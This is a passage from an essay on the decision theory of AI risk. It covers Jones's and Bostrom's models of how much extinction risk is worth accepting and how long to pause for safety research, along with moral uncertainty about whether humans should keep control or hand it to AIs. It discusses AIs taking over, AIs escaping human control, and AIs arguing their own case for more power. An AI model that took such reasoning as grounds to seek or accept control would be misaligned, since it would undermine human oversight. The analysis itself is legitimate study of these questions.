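0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × *b* × 1 = 1 + 0.5*b*

If delay has no downside, waiting is better only if *q* is greater than *b*. Humans have a poor record of giving up power, so a critic can reasonably ask why anyone expects *q* to be higher.

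The AIs that *b* describes have a worthless future, and most of them would be unlikely to return control. One commenter imagined paperclip maximisers that reflect for a long time on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. Machines that felt nothing but had kind goals could be an exception, since they might step aside if they learned that nobody was enjoying the world they had made. But people would have to design such machines deliberately.

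### Growth against the risk of extinction

Delay can also lead to deaths. Barnett argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity could almost certainly transform medicine too, so people alive today may benefit from faster development. He thinks delay makes sense for someone who puts the chance of extinction very high, such as above 50%, or who is unusually averse to risk. For someone who puts the chance below about 15%, he thinks acceleration is the more pragmatic personal choice.

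Barnett refers to *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper by the economist Chad Jones. Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that raises consumption (what people spend on goods and services) by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He admits that he made up the risk figure. In his model, people should stop when a year of life is worth more than 10 times a year's consumption (10% growth ÷ 1% risk). He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption at about $40,000, so the multiple is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and another dollar matters less to them.

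How fast the multiple rises depends on how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the multiple is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption compared with today's. It reaches the limit of 10 after 40 years, when people are about 55 times richer. By then the total chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or about 33%. But if the yearly risk is 2%, the limit is 5, and people should never start because the multiple is already 6.

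Jones also considers a case in which wellbeing has a ceiling. If today's life is worth 6, even infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. The multiple is then 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when people are 57% richer, so they should run the AI for only four and a half years and accept a 4% risk.

In a second model, people face the risk of extinction once, when they first use the AI. The AI raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year and may also halve the annual death rate, which is otherwise 1%. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting. A higher *γ* means extra money loses value faster as people get richer.

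| *γ* | AI brings only growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make so much difference because the limit on the value of extra wealth doesn't apply to them. If extra wealth soon stops mattering, people should accept very little risk to get it, but they might still accept a large risk of early death for the chance to live to 200.

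These figures don't show that society should take a 29% risk. The model compares using the AI with never using it, and Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many people would find extinction worse. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends the model to include safety progress during a pause. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden found that some pause was best in certain cases.

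### Bostrom on when to launch

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is mainly about waiting to develop superintelligence. In his astronomical waste argument, Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live, but here he considers only people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and points out that about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

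Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, would increase average remaining life if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

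Bostrom adds that the risk can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. One critic objected that the calculation would then favour killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could have very long lives. Bostrom replied that he wasn't calling such a risk acceptable. His first model leaves out how years of life are distributed and whether the thousandth year is worth as much as the fortieth, but he adds considerations like these in later models.

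He then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *p* be the initial risk, *s* the rate at which research reduces it, and *m* and *n* the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The wait that maximises average remaining life is:

(1 ÷ *s*) × ln(*p*(*m* + *s*) ÷ (*m* − *n*))

If the result is negative, people should launch at once. Suppose the initial risk is 50%. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about 9.4 years, and the risk at launch is still about 19%. If research removes half the remaining risk each year, the best wait falls to 3.9 years, because the work is soon done. If it removes only a hundredth, people should launch immediately, because too many would die while they waited for a small improvement.

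Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to be worth studying. He therefore suggests reaching that point quickly, then being ready to pause before full deployment, often for months or a few years. He thinks testing during the pause is valuable only if the people in charge would act on the results, which is the condition that *q* represents. He also worries that a pause could become permanent, partly because people may postpone the launch each time a new date arrives. In that case, *q* could be low even if nobody was biased towards humans.

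Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom denies that his analysis by itself supports any particular policy. In the discussion of the paper, a critic objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tenuous chance of immortality. The paper's first model does have this problem, because it favours any gamble with more than about a 3% chance of success, and humanity would soon go extinct if it kept taking such gambles. Bostrom's calculation also leaves out a reason to refuse them, which is that a person may care about her grandchildren's grandchildren.

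The arguments for speed also concern a different delay from the one in the option value argument. People now alive lose out if nobody builds an AI that can cure them, but they don't obviously lose anything if humans build one and stay in charge of it. Nadia's father would still get his treatment. Jones and Bostrom both count an AI that helps people as success and one that kills them as failure, so their models give people now alive a reason to want friendly AI soon, not to hand the future to unaligned AI. The two delays are hard to separate only if learning to make a powerful AI friendly takes a long time.

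### Dividing confidence between moral theories

Nadia may be unsure about morality as well as AI. Suppose she gives total utilitarianism a 60% chance of being right and gives 40% to a view that permits loyalty to humans. If that view only permits loyalty, she can do what utilitarianism requires without violating either theory. The two conflict only if the second view also gives her a reason to keep humans in charge, such as Cohen's reason to preserve valuable things that already exist.

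Suppose it does, and she has learned that the AI-run future is worth 2. For a utilitarian, handing over control gains 1. If it loses 2 on the other view, its expected value is:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

She should then keep humans in control. If it loses only 1, the result is +0.2 and she should hand over control. Her decision depends on the size of a loss under one theory relative to a gain under another, and there is no agreed scale for comparing them.

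She could instead imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to her confidence in it, and the delegates bargain. The loyal delegates might care most about Earth and the utilitarians about the other stars, so each side could get most of what it wanted. Bostrom told a critic that he wouldn't endorse his own focus on existing people all things considered, but that it might deserve a "caucus in a 'moral parliament'".

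The theories conflict much less while no one knows what an AI-run future would be worth. A loyalist opposes an immediate handover because she wants humans in charge. A utilitarian also opposes it if he expects waiting to do little harm and people to act on what they learn in the meantime. Both have reason to prevent a takeover by AIs that might create nothing of value, and both would want any AIs that escaped human control to care about others.

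They may disagree about how long to delay building powerful AI. A utilitarian who counts future generations, or a loyalist who wants humanity to last, can accept a very long wait for a small reduction in risk. Someone who counts only people now alive would usually accept a much shorter one. But even a person who counts future generations shouldn't always wait until AI is perfectly safe, because another disaster might strike first. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors should accept even more risk.

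Some people think moral uncertainty is a reason to protect humanity's options, since our descendants may understand morality better than we do. Lukas Gloor, quoted in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, thinks this argument offers little to those who care most about preventing suffering, because if careful altruists control the future, they will already have prevented most of it. He expects most of the danger to come from futures in which compassionate people have lost control, so he would rather work on preventing those futures directly.

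Nadia can still do something about *q*. She could campaign for governments to state publicly, in advance, what evidence would justify giving AIs more power, and to let people with no stake in the result judge whether that evidence exists. AIs could argue their own case. She should welcome such arrangements if she supports human control because it keeps the choice open. If she opposes all of them, she probably wants humans to stay in charge whatever the evidence shows.
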